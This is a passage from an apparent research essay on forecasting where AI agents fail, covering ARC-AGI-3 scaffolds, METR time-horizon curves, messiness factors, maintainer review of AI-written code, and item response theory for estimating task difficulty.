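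The improvement is large, but one published comparison exaggerates it. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares the 38.3% with the official 7.8%, which would be almost a fivefold gain, but OpenAI said the score had tripled. Zeng, Wang and colleagues report in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the same model scored 13.3% on the 25 public games, about a third of 38.3%. So the 38.3% probably comes from the public games, which are easier than the games used for the official score.

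Claude Opus 5's lead in July is also hard to interpret. ARC Prize credited it to better logical reasoning, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. But people disagreed about whether ARC Prize had tested OpenAI's model through an older interface that lacked features Anthropic's already offered. François Chollet, who devised the ARC tests, replied that it is fair to use general settings available to every customer, but not scaffolds made for the benchmark.

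The cleanest comparison is in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which tested one model under both setups at six levels of reasoning effort. These are the results at four of them:

| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

More reasoning helped the model a lot when it kept losing its earlier thoughts, but hardly at all when it kept them. Without those thoughts, the model had apparently spent much of its effort working out the same things again. Astra at maximum effort, with its reasoning preserved, used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had wrongly expected that people would still be more efficient than AI even after models could finish the games.

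Scaffolds can also help in ways other than preserving reasoning. Zeng and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against all earlier events in the game, and use it to plan. This method scored 99% on the public games with Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, although the scaffold reran low-scoring games with the stronger model and kept the better result. *ARC-AGI-3* warns against relying on public scores because designers can study those games.

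Some evidence supports the warning. Before launch, the foundation had hired researchers to build scaffolds around three games, then tested the scaffolds on other games. On a variant of TR87, Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a scaffold and 97.1% with one from Duke University that let it search its own history with code. On BP35, it scored 0% with or without the scaffold. The TR87 result shows that the model could read the screen and use the controls well enough to win, so poor perception did not cause its original failure on that game.

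Weaker models also gain from a good scaffold. On ARC Prize's list, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scores 78.1% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of static puzzles, but only 5.8% on ARC-AGI-3. The agent in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) used a compressed open model that fits on one graphics card. It tested its ideas in short bursts of actions and kept files of confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable code. It scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard of the 2026 ARC-AGI-3 competition without training on the test games. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning entry scored 72.56% on the final evaluation. These systems were built for the contest, so their scores are weaker evidence of how the same models would handle an unfamiliar task.

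### Which features still separate easy games from hard ones

A game's length does not predict whether a language model will fail at it. In May 2026, Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red, which Opus 4.5 had played for roughly 200,000 steps without finishing. Yet Opus 4.7 scored 0.18% on new games that people finish in minutes. Pokémon is longer and hides far more of its world, so ranking the games by length and partial observability would have given the wrong order of difficulty. The comparison is rough, because the Pokémon run had no limit on attempts and used a scaffold adapted to the game. But the model also knew a great deal about Pokémon and nothing about the new games, and unfamiliarity is not one of the four features.

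Lack of feedback better explains where runs stalled. In Silph Co., Victory Road and ka59, the model believed something false and got no prompt feedback to correct it. The Safari Zone was easier because the model had a sound search plan and could record which places it had checked. But sparse feedback no longer stops the strongest agents in small games with fixed rules. ARC-AGI-3 gives no reward before the end of a level, and GPT-6.2 Astra still scored 100%.

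The evidence is strongest for limited memory, because ARC Prize changed how much the model retained while keeping the model and games the same. Limited memory therefore depends on the agent's setup as much as on the game. A forecaster with only a description of cd82 could not have known whether GPT-5.6 Sol would stop at the first level or finish the sixth.

The effect of unrecoverable errors on language models remains largely untested. Some ARC-AGI-3 games have an undo action, and a Pokémon player who loses a battle can try again. Earlier Claude models lost progress in caves when they used the move Dig, but they could repeat the work. NetHack ends at the first death, and the models tested in BALROG did worst on it, but it is also longer than the benchmark's other five games and shows the player less information. Testing the effect of permanent death would require two versions of the same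 game, one of which lets the agent return to an earlier point.

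## Does the length of a task predict where agents fail at real work?

Ranking Pokémon and ARC-AGI-3 by length put them in the wrong order of difficulty. Among software tasks, however, agents fail more often on longer ones, where length is the time a person needs to finish the task. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, based one of the best-known measures of AI progress, the *time horizon*, on this pattern. An agent's time horizon is the length of the tasks it has a given chance of completing, usually 50%.

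### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out a certain type of file from four file names, took people a few seconds. Converting data from one format to another took 56 minutes, and speeding up a trading program with custom graphics-card code took eight hours.

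The method has three steps:

1. Skilled people do each task against the clock. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. If nobody has a successful time, researchers estimate one.
2. Each agent attempts each task about eight times, and every run counts as a success or a failure.
3. A program fits a curve of success against the logarithm of human time, separately for each agent.

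The curve is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the human time, h is the agent's 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. It resembles the curve that Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo fitted to Atari results, but they inferred a game's difficulty from which programs passed it. METR instead uses human time, which it can measure before any agent tries the task.

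Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person two hours and an 80% chance of completing tasks that take a person 24 minutes. This fivefold gap is typical, since Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. These figures give a β of 0.86. For a task that takes a person eight hours, t/h is 4 and 4^0.86 is 3.3, so the agent's chance of success is 1/(1 + 3.3), or 23%. Agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

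The estimates have risen quickly:

| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The first five rows come from a larger suite of 228 tasks that METR introduced in January 2026. That March, METR corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered its horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%. The Opus 4.6 estimate includes the correction, and its interval comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

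The interval for Opus 4.6 is wide because the suite had too few hard tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks took eight hours or more, none took over 30 hours, and METR had timed people on only five of those 31. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that suite. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and still could not put an upper limit on what the model could do.

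METR has since added much longer tasks in an update published on November 20, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Between 2019 and early 2025, it doubled about every seven months.

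Estimates near the limit of a task suite also depend on the choice of curve. In March, METR (2026) changed the Opus 4.6 data to count every task under 15 minutes as a success. This could only improve the model's record, but removing the failures on easy tasks made the fitted curve steeper, which lowered the 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9. Excluding tasks that were publicly available online reduced the estimate to 7 hours 11 minutes.

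The growth rate is more reliable than any single estimate of the time horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

### Why success might fall with length

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, offered a simple explanation in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). If an agent has the same chance of making a fatal error in every minute of a task, counted in human time, its chance of success is

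P(success) = 2^(−t/h)

Radioactive atoms decay in the same way, and h is the half-life. An agent with a half-life of two hours has a 50% chance of completing a two-hour task, 25% for a four-hour task and 6% for an eight-hour task.

This model makes a prediction that researchers can check. An agent's 80% horizon should be 32% of its 50% horizon, or about a third. Kwa and colleagues measured between a quarter and a sixth, so success falls faster at first than a constant error rate implies, and more slowly later. One way to allow for this is a Weibull curve, which engineers use to describe how long parts last:

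P(success) = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

If k is 1, this is Ord's model. If k is below 1, the risk of failure per minute is lower for longer tasks. When METR fitted a Weibull curve to its data, the curve predicted results on tasks left out of the fit about as well as its usual curve did.

The table applies all three curves to the agent with a two-hour horizon. The METR and Weibull curves also match the agent's 80% chance of success at 24 minutes, which gives k = 0.70.

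| Human time | METR's curve | Constant error rate | Weibull curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 93% | 97% | 92% |
| 24 minutes | 80% | 87% | 80% |
| 2 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 23% | 6% | 16% |
| 40 hours | 7% | 0.0001% | 0.3% |

For tasks of up to two hours, METR's curve and the Weibull curve would be hard to tell apart. For a task of one working week, METR's curve gives a chance of success more than 20 times as high. A forecast about tasks much longer than an agent's horizon therefore depends mostly on which curve is used, and the data provide little basis for choosing between them.

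The slower fall in success rates on long tasks doesn't rule out a constant error rate within each task. If some kinds of task have high error rates and others have low ones, nearly all the successes on eight-hour tasks will come from the kinds with low error rates, and the average success rate will fall more slowly than either single-rate model predicts.

It is less clear which errors would be fatal. Kwa and colleagues note that in very few of their tasks can a single mistake ruin a run, apart from submitting an answer too early. Other mistakes usually ruin a run only if the agent fails to notice or fix them. They read 31 failed runs by a late-2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1, a reasoning model from 2024. GPT-4 kept repeating an action that didn't work in 12 of its runs, while o1 did so in only 2. But o1 gave up early or submitted unchecked work in 16, compared with 8 for GPT-4. The failed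 o1 runs were also on harder tasks, which may account for some of the difference.

### Experiments that make tasks longer

In METR's suite, longer tasks also tend to need more skill, so a fall in success could come from the length or the skill required. Sinha, Arun and colleagues separated the two in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025). They gave models a list of words with a number for each, then told them at every turn which words' numbers to add to a running total. The prompts supplied the plan and all the knowledge needed, so the models only had to keep carrying out the steps.

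If a model gets each step right with a constant probability p, it has an even chance of completing ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps. That is 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. A small improvement on short tasks can therefore produce a large one on long tasks, which may partly explain why time horizons have grown so fast.

But accuracy per step fell as the run went on, even in models that had made no errors at the start. Part of the cause was the models' own mistakes. When the researchers put more wrong answers into the record of earlier turns, the models made more errors in later turns. Larger models still had this problem, while models that reasoned before answering largely avoided it. The Claude model that got lost in Cinnabar Mansion had similar trouble with the mistakes in its notes.

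An agent that builds on its own errors becomes more likely to fail as it continues, but one that checks and repairs its work may be able to continue almost indefinitely. Ord's constant failure rate lies between these two cases, and it may fit an average over many tasks without describing any one run.

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage*, tested agents on lengthened versions of more realistic tasks. They collected over 3,100 runs by versions of GPT-5 and Claude 4 in four domains: websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. They defined a task's length as the smallest number of useful actions needed to complete it. For instance, finding and buying wireless headphones for under $200 takes eight. A task therefore doesn't count as long just because an agent tries one simple step 50 times.

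Wang and colleagues then extended the tasks in two ways. In operating systems and databases, they inserted extra steps that no agent could skip, such as permission checks. For websites and robots, they joined several separate tasks into one. Success fell sharply as tasks grew longer, but the length at which it fell varied widely between domains. A robot agent that reliably moved one coloured cube could fail completely when the task required three moves in a row, while web agents could cope with a similar number of steps. They concluded that no single breaking point applies to all domains.

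Some of the decline is arithmetic, since an agent with a 90% chance of completing each of five separate tasks has a 59% chance of completing them all. METR avoids this by excluding work that people could easily split up. It would count 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times.

As tasks got longer, a larger share of failures also came from bad plans and from forgetting, such as losing track of a condition in the instructions. A language model assigned these causes. Wang's team compared its labels with people's on 40 runs and found agreement of 0.84, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Human annotators agreed with one another less, at 0.61, so the categories leave room for judgement. Still, the shift in causes suggests that an agent with a better memory could handle longer tasks without being more accurate at each step, as happened on ARC-AGI-3.

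### Tasks of the same length

Task length predicts agents' success well across tasks that take people anywhere from seconds to many hours. Kwa and colleagues report that the logarithm of the time a person needs accounts for about 80% of the variation in average success rates. But a forecaster often has to choose between tasks that would take a person about the same time, and length does little to distinguish those.

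METR at one point estimated that GPT-5 would succeed half the time on tasks that take humans 2 hours 17 minutes, a length METR calls GPT-5's time horizon. METR reported that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded in every run on about a third, failed in every run on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each run had been an independent coin toss, GPT-5 would have succeeded in all six of METR's usual runs on only one task in 64. The 50% success rate therefore came largely from mixing tasks GPT-5 could do with tasks it couldn't, and the time humans needed did not distinguish them.

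The example involves few tasks. *How to game the METR plot* reports that the original suite had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, so a third of the tasks in the narrower range would be four or five at most. But rounding can't explain the gap between one in three and one in 64.

Kwa and colleagues also tested agents on real jobs from one of METR's code repositories. The easiest job for the people who maintain the code was writing simple comments in ten Python files, which took them less than five minutes. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, all long since superseded, never completed it in 30 runs.

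The maintainers' time was misleading because they already knew the code. An outside contractor took 93 minutes on the same job, and contractors generally took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. For o1, which had a horizon of about 39 minutes, METR's curve with a typical slope gives an 85% chance of success on a five-minute task and 32% on a 93-minute one. Overall, contractors' times fitted the agents' results much better than maintainers' times did.

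They don't explain everything, however. Another job, fixing a missing-file error, took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. It was almost as long as the comments job by either measure, yet o1 averaged 0.875 out of 1 on the missing-file error and 0 on the comments. With so few jobs and runs, this shows only that scores can differ widely between tasks of similar length. METR also found lower success on what it calls "messier" tasks after allowing for length.

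### What human time includes

Episode length in a game is the number of decisions the player makes. The time a person takes on a real task also depends on how much they have to read, remember, look up and check. A task might take someone three hours because it has hundreds of steps, or because one step requires a fact that takes three hours to find. In the second case, a language model may already know the fact and finish in minutes.

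Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 human attempts to see how people spent their time. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, reading the instructions and working out how to submit an answer took between a quarter and three quarters of the time. Across all the recordings, people spent more than a quarter of their time reminding themselves of relevant information, such as how to make a particular network connection.

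*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Difficulty for AI hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, and elsewhere it rose almost in a straight line. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. One possible explanation is that reading and setup take up much of a 20-minute task, so it contains little more actual work than a 5-minute one.

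Human time combines a task's length with its difficulty, so in one respect it is more useful than a count of steps: it would reflect some of the difficulty of working out what to do. On Atari, Skiing was much harder to learn than Atlantis, a far longer game. But the combination also makes a failure harder to explain, because a forecaster cannot tell from a long human time whether the agent will run out of memory, lack a skill or make a mistake it cannot undo.

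### Other kinds of work

The relationship between human completion time and agent success also varies by type of work. METR (2026) reported in January that horizons in mathematics were fairly similar to those in software, but that horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because of poor perception. At that ratio, an agent with a two-hour horizon in software would have a horizon of one to three minutes in visual computer use. The same post puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

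A model's time horizon on software tasks can be a poor guide to its performance on unfamiliar tasks. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's software horizon at 12 hours, yet the model scored only 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3, whose games people finish in minutes. The scoring rule and the scaffold explain part of that low score, but a forecaster who knew only the model's horizon and the length of the games would have expected it to do very well.

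Even within software, other measures of a task's size can fail to predict success. METR cites an OpenAI test on freelance programming jobs in which a job's price, which ought to reflect the hours it takes, did not correlate with whether a model succeeded. METR's researcher could not explain why.

The November update includes work that calls for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Similarly, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six leading models on the work of Epoch AI, a research organisation, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

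Companies' internal figures also show much shorter horizons. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares them with METR-style horizons extrapolated from an index of benchmark scores. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam argues that real work is far messier than the benchmarks, though some of the gap may come from converting the index to METR's scale.

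Much of the remaining difference might come from whose time is used to measure a task's length. OpenAI reported a 46% success rate on research tasks of two to four hours, which implies a 50% horizon of roughly that length, while recent models' horizon on METR's tasks is about a working week. If OpenAI's estimates refer to researchers who know the company's code, and outsiders would need 5 to 18 times as long, as they did in METR's repository, two to four hours becomes 10 to 72 hours, a range that includes a 40-hour week. The ratio comes from only a handful of small jobs, so it may not hold for research at OpenAI, but two forecasts for the same agent could differ about tenfold simply because one uses an employee's time and the other a newcomer's.

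## Which other features of a task make agents stall?

Agents can succeed at one task and fail at another that takes a person just as long. Kwa and colleagues tried to explain part of that difference by rating their tasks for *messiness*, the ways real work tends to be harder than a benchmark. Two contractors and a researcher checked each task longer than about a minute for 16 such factors, and a task's messiness score is the number it has.

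| Factor | A task has it if |
|---|---|
| Real-life source | It comes from a real problem or represents a whole real job, and nobody has simplified it |
| Limited resource | Success depends on careful use of something that runs out |
| Hard to reset | The agent can't easily get back to the starting state |
| Irreversible mistakes | An early mistake could permanently lower the best possible score |
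| Changing environment | Things that matter change even if the agent does nothing |
| Unclear causes | It is hard to tell whether the agent's own actions caused an effect |
| Not purely automatic scoring | A program does not do all the scoring |
| Unstated purpose | A solution could meet the written conditions and still be useless, and the scoring checks for this |
| Unstated scoring | The instructions omit scoring details that affect the best approach |
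| Opponents | Another agent or program takes advantage of weak play |
| No way to check | The task provides no check on the answer, and checking it takes real work |
| Real-time coordination | The agent has to work with others live or manage several processes at once |
| Self-modification | The agent has to change its own code or build itself a tool |
| Self-improvement | The agent has to make itself permanently better at a wide range of tasks |
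| Information seeking | The agent has to find out things it couldn't know in advance |
| Novel situation | An unusual constraint causes much of the difficulty |

Several of these task features resemble the game features. Irreversible mistakes are a form of delayed danger, and having no way to check an answer is much like having sparse reward. Unclear causes make credit assignment harder. For example, an agent trying to speed up a computer network that sometimes slows down by itself can't easily tell whether its latest change caused a slowdown. A need to seek information implies partial observability. Task length isn't on the list because the researchers had already accounted for how long tasks take humans.

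Some factors are defined more strictly than their names suggest. A limited resource counts only if it matters more than the usual limits on time and money, as a fixed number of guesses would. Raters counted a task as hard to reset only if the agent could not simply retrace its steps, and they ignored obviously reckless acts such as deleting the whole workspace. They counted a task as having irreversible mistakes if they judged that a person with the right background but less skill than most would have more than a 20% chance of doing permanent damage in the first half of the work.

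The researchers then compared each task's success rate with the rate its length would predict. On the 97 tasks in the largest part of the suite, each extra factor was associated with a success rate about 8.1 percentage points lower. A task with six factors would have a success rate about 32 points lower than a task with two that takes people equally long. The messiness score accounted for about a quarter of the variation that length left unexplained (R² = 0.251).

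This is a correlation. The score counts all 16 factors equally, and the paper doesn't separately estimate the effect of irreversible mistakes or any other factor. Messier tasks also tended to be longer, and very few short tasks were messy. Kwa and colleagues say they chose the factors partly because current models seemed to struggle with them, so the score may work less well for much older or newer models. The 2016 taxonomy of Atari games had a similar weakness, because its designers knew DQN's scores when they sorted the games.

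The estimate also can't be applied to very messy work, because no task scored above 8 for messiness and the average was 3.2. The researchers would score writing a good research paper between 9 and 15. Extending the line to 15 would put the success rate 96 percentage points below that of a task of average messiness and the same length.

Agents succeeded less often on messy tasks, but their progress on them did not lag. Among tasks that take people under an hour, success rates rose by 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 in both the messier and the cleaner group. A forecaster could have used messiness to lower the estimated chance of success on a given task, but would have been wrong to expect progress on messy tasks to stop.

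### How runs go wrong

Kwa and colleagues sorted failed runs by cause and found that o1 repeated failed actions far less often than GPT-4 but gave up early more often. Bad plans and faulty reasoning were about equally common in both models. In one debugging task, GPT-4 Turbo put a backslash in the wrong place and tried many times to fix it before giving up. In a similar task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet put new code in the wrong place and failed several times to correct it with an editing command, but eventually rewrote the whole file.

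The scaffold changed along with the model. GPT-4's scaffold ran whatever command the model produced, while o1's had the model propose six actions at each step, score them, and carry out the best. Some of the drop in repetition may therefore come from the scaffold. The samples are also small.

A run that ends early can be harder to notice than a loop because the agent submits an answer, often before looking at all the code it needed.

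Roig (2025), in *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?*, read 900 runs by three open models on ten kinds of office task, such as finding a figure in a database or calculating an average from a spreadsheet. Four patterns recurred:

- The model acted before checking, for instance by guessing the names of a database's columns instead of listing them.
- When something named in the instructions was missing, the model substituted something similar.
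- Irrelevant files or tables misled it.
- On longer or more demanding tasks, it produced badly formed commands or got caught in loops.

So loops still occurred in late 2025, at least in these models, which ran without a separate reasoning stage. Size was a poor guide to reliability. Llama 4 Maverick, with 400 billion parameters, did only slightly better on some of the tasks than Granite 4 Small, with 32 billion. DeepSeek V3.1 did best. It also beat an earlier version with the same architecture, and Roig attributes the improvement to additional reinforcement learning. Roig developed the categories while reading, so another reader might have divided the failures differently.

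Agents also acted before checking in METR's runs. In a task with an unfamiliar programming interface, the instructions included the location of the documentation, but agents typically guessed at commands and read the documentation only after an error. When a file had an unknown text encoding, even the best models tried one encoding after another, and none used the standard command that identifies it. In both cases, agents could have found the hidden information by looking for it.

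### Tasks that nobody could finish

Sometimes an agent makes no progress because the task is impossible with the tools it has, and the right response is to stop. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (Cheng, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents recognise this. The researchers ran three strong models on 2,327 tasks from four existing benchmarks and recorded which tools each model used when it succeeded. If all the successful runs on a task had certain tools in common, they removed those tools. For example, a task that requires a payment becomes impossible without the payment tool. This produced 1,036 tasks that were meant to be impossible. People checked 283 of them and confirmed that over 94% could not be done.

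Nine models then attempted the impossible tasks, with instructions to judge first whether the task was feasible and to reply with a stop signal if a necessary tool was missing. GPT-5.5 still went ahead 23.5% of the time, and Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, 73.9%. On τ-bench, where the agent deals with customers over several turns, DeepSeek-V4-Flash went ahead on 99% of the impossible tasks. An agent not warned about missing tools would probably do worse.

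Continuing with impossible tasks was not a sign of low ability. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the highest success rate on the original tasks, 59.6%, but continued with 54.6% of the impossible ones. The two models that stopped most reliably, GPT-5.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, had the lowest success rates on the original tasks, at 51.1% and 50.1%. They may have been better at spotting missing tools or more willing to stop in general, and the error rate on impossible tasks doesn't show which.

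Changing the scaffold so that one agent planned and another carried out the plan cut the average error rate from 54.6% to 17.5%. Letting the models reason before answering also helped. These are controlled comparisons, so they provide better evidence about causes than the messiness scores do. They also show that the task description alone is not enough to predict whether an agent will waste time on the task. In Cheng and colleagues' example, continuing cost more than ten times as much as stopping early.

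### Work that is hard to check

Unclear feedback seems to make tasks harder for agents. Kwa and colleagues report that two of the hardest tasks for their length involved guessing a hidden mathematical function when each test of a guess used up a limited resource. But those tasks combined poor feedback with limited resources, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the difficulty.

Better evidence comes from scoring the same work in two ways: *automatic scoring*, where a program, usually a set of tests, checks whether code does what it should, and *holistic scoring*, where a person judges whether the work is good enough to use. METR (2025) gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 real jobs from two large open-source projects. The projects' maintainers had taken an average of 1.3 hours per job. The agent passed the maintainers' tests in 38% of runs. METR staff then reviewed 15 of the results and found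 none that the projects could have accepted without more work.

| Problem | 11 runs that failed the tests | 4 runs that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests for the new code | 91% | 100% |
| Poor or missing documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems with code quality | 64% | 50% |

The success rate on the tests was about what Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one-hour time horizon would predict. The agent could often do the main part of the job, but such jobs have several requirements, and missing any one makes the result unusable as it stands. Reviewers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix even the work that passed the tests.

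The sample was small. Even if 18% of the agent's work were acceptable, a sample of 15 would contain none about one time in 20. The two projects also had unusually high standards. METR (2026) therefore repeated the comparison with 296 pieces of AI-written code for problems in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark drawn from open-source projects. Four maintainers from three of the projects judged the code without knowing whether a person or an AI had written it.

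Maintainers don't always agree with earlier decisions, so METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. They accepted 68% of these. METR divided the models' acceptance rates by that figure, so a model whose work they accepted 34% of the time would score 50%. After this adjustment, the models' scores were still about 24 percentage points lower than with automatic scoring, and roughly half of the work that passed the tests was not good enough to accept.

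Both methods judged the same code, so differences between tasks or agents can't explain the gap. But the gap doesn't prove that agents neglect whatever a program can't check, because the agents had one attempt and no comments from a reviewer, while a human programmer usually gets to revise. METR does not consider the gap a basic limit on the models' abilities, and thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems.

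Code quality also improved with newer models. Claude 4 Opus had only slightly more work accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but much more of its rejected work had passed the tests and failed only on quality. Claude 4.5 Sonnet then improved mainly on quality. Overall, maintainers' scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than automatic scores, but the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR included only models that were the best available at release. The evidence that agents lag on hard-to-check work is therefore weak, and all of these models are now old.

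### Differences between jobs at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents finished 79% of training-run monitoring work without human help, compared with 25% of work on writing the code that serves models. According to EconoTimes, this work was done between 1 August and 18 October.

The two kinds of work may differ in length, which could explain some of the gap. In October, success fell from 46% on tasks of two to four hours to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. If the same trend held for shorter and longer tasks, a 79% success rate would correspond to a task of about 18 minutes and a 25% success rate to one of about 12 hours. Length alone could therefore explain the gap only if the coding jobs took people about 40 times as long as the monitoring jobs, which is possible but seems unlikely. The calculation is rough because each length band also mixes different kinds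 of work.

Ease of checking doesn't obviously explain the difference either. Programmers can test whether code for running a model gives the right output and measure its speed. Monitoring, by contrast, has at least one of METR's messiness factors, since a training run keeps changing whether or not the agent acts. Someone who counted factors might have ranked the two jobs in the wrong order. Perhaps writing this code requires more knowledge of the company's systems, but the published figures don't test that.

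These observations come from ordinary work, where researchers choose which tasks to give the agents. OpenAI warns that those choices may have changed between March and October. A team that gives agents only its easiest coding tasks would also have a higher success rate than one that gives them everything.

Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, describes the 25% figure as a 75% failure rate. That is too harsh, because the remaining 75% can include jobs that the agent finished with some help. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* reports that, over six months, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. An agent that stalls but recovers after one hint is much more useful than one that can't finish, but a measure of unaided success counts both as failures.

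### Mistakes that can't be undone

There is much less evidence on irreversibility. It is one of METR's 16 messiness factors, but the suite has few irreversible tasks, partly because they make it more expensive to collect successful human attempts. Programmers can also usually undo mistakes, because they keep old versions of their files. The messiness result is therefore weak evidence of how agents would perform at work where a wrong action can't be undone.

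Step limits cause a milder version of the problem. Roig's runs stopped after 20 turns, and one task required the agent to create a tree of folders and files. Whether the agent could recover from its mistakes depended on the method it chose. If it created the folders and files one at a time, too many failed attempts could use up its turns, even though it could have corrected each mistake, whereas an agent that wrote a short program could finish in one turn.

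None of these studies gave agents the same task with and without a way to undo mistakes. Cheng and colleagues measured wasted computation, which is usually much less harmful than, say, sending a payment to the wrong person. Irreversible actions may well need more human supervision because their consequences are worse, but that doesn't mean agents fail at them more often.

### Missing context

Real work often depends on things that the people doing it already know, such as why a colleague wrote code in a certain way. On METR's internal jobs, outside contractors and AI models both did worse than the maintainers. The contractors often didn't know the tools the code used, while the models knew the tools but had trouble with the larger context of a working codebase.

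An agent can lack context because the information is private or because the agent hasn't looked for it. The projects in METR's 2025 study had public discussions and well-documented rules, and the researchers checked that the tasks required no private knowledge. The agent still left out documentation and tests expected in those projects. Giving it access to more information might not have helped unless something also prompted it to look.

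Kwa and colleagues ran one controlled test of how messiness affects agents. In the original task, the agent had to find a fact in a collection of research files, and the question referred to the document as "the AR report". For the messier version, they gave the folders random numbers and the files meaningless names, and replaced the reference to the report with an instruction to search all the files.

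| Version | o1's success rate | Time people needed |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 34% | 24 minutes |
| Scrambled names | 50% | 53 minutes |

People took more than twice as long with the scrambled names, but o1 did better with them. In the original version, it often searched for the exact words "AR report", found nothing because the document used the name "ARA report", and guessed. Without the name, it searched more widely and found the right file more often.

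This was a single task with about a hundred runs in all. If each version had 50 runs, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten. The researchers also changed the question and the file names together, so the test can't isolate the effect of scrambling the names. But both human time and a count of messiness factors would have predicted that o1 would do worse on the second version. A slightly wrong clue seems to have hurt o1's performance, though a person could easily see past it and it is not one of the 16 factors.

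## How well can failure be predicted before an agent tries the task?

Researchers can use past results to estimate how much each feature of a task matters, instead of counting every messiness factor equally. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026) note in *Agent Psychometrics* that running one agent on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified costs $350 to $500 on average, so designers would like to judge a task's difficulty without many trial runs.

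### Turning past results into a forecast

The method starts from item response theory, which Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo applied to Atari games. Its simplest version leaves out discrimination:

P(success) = σ(θ − b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

As before, θ is the agent's ability and b is the task's difficulty. METR's time-horizon curve has the same form, but b is replaced by a constant times the logarithm of the time a human takes to do the task.

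By itself, the formula is no use for a new task, because b comes from the results of agents that have already tried it. Ge and colleagues added a way to estimate b from a description:

1. They collected public records of which agents had solved which tasks, and fitted an ability for each agent and a difficulty for each task.
2. Claude Opus 4.6 and a second model rated each task on 15 features, mostly on scales of 1 to 5.
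3. A regression found the weights that best reproduced the fitted difficulties when the weighted ratings were added up.
4. For a new task, they calculated b from its ratings and put it into the formula with the agent's known ability.

They also tried *embeddings*, long lists of numbers that a language model produces as it reads a task. People can't interpret these numbers the way they can interpret a rating.

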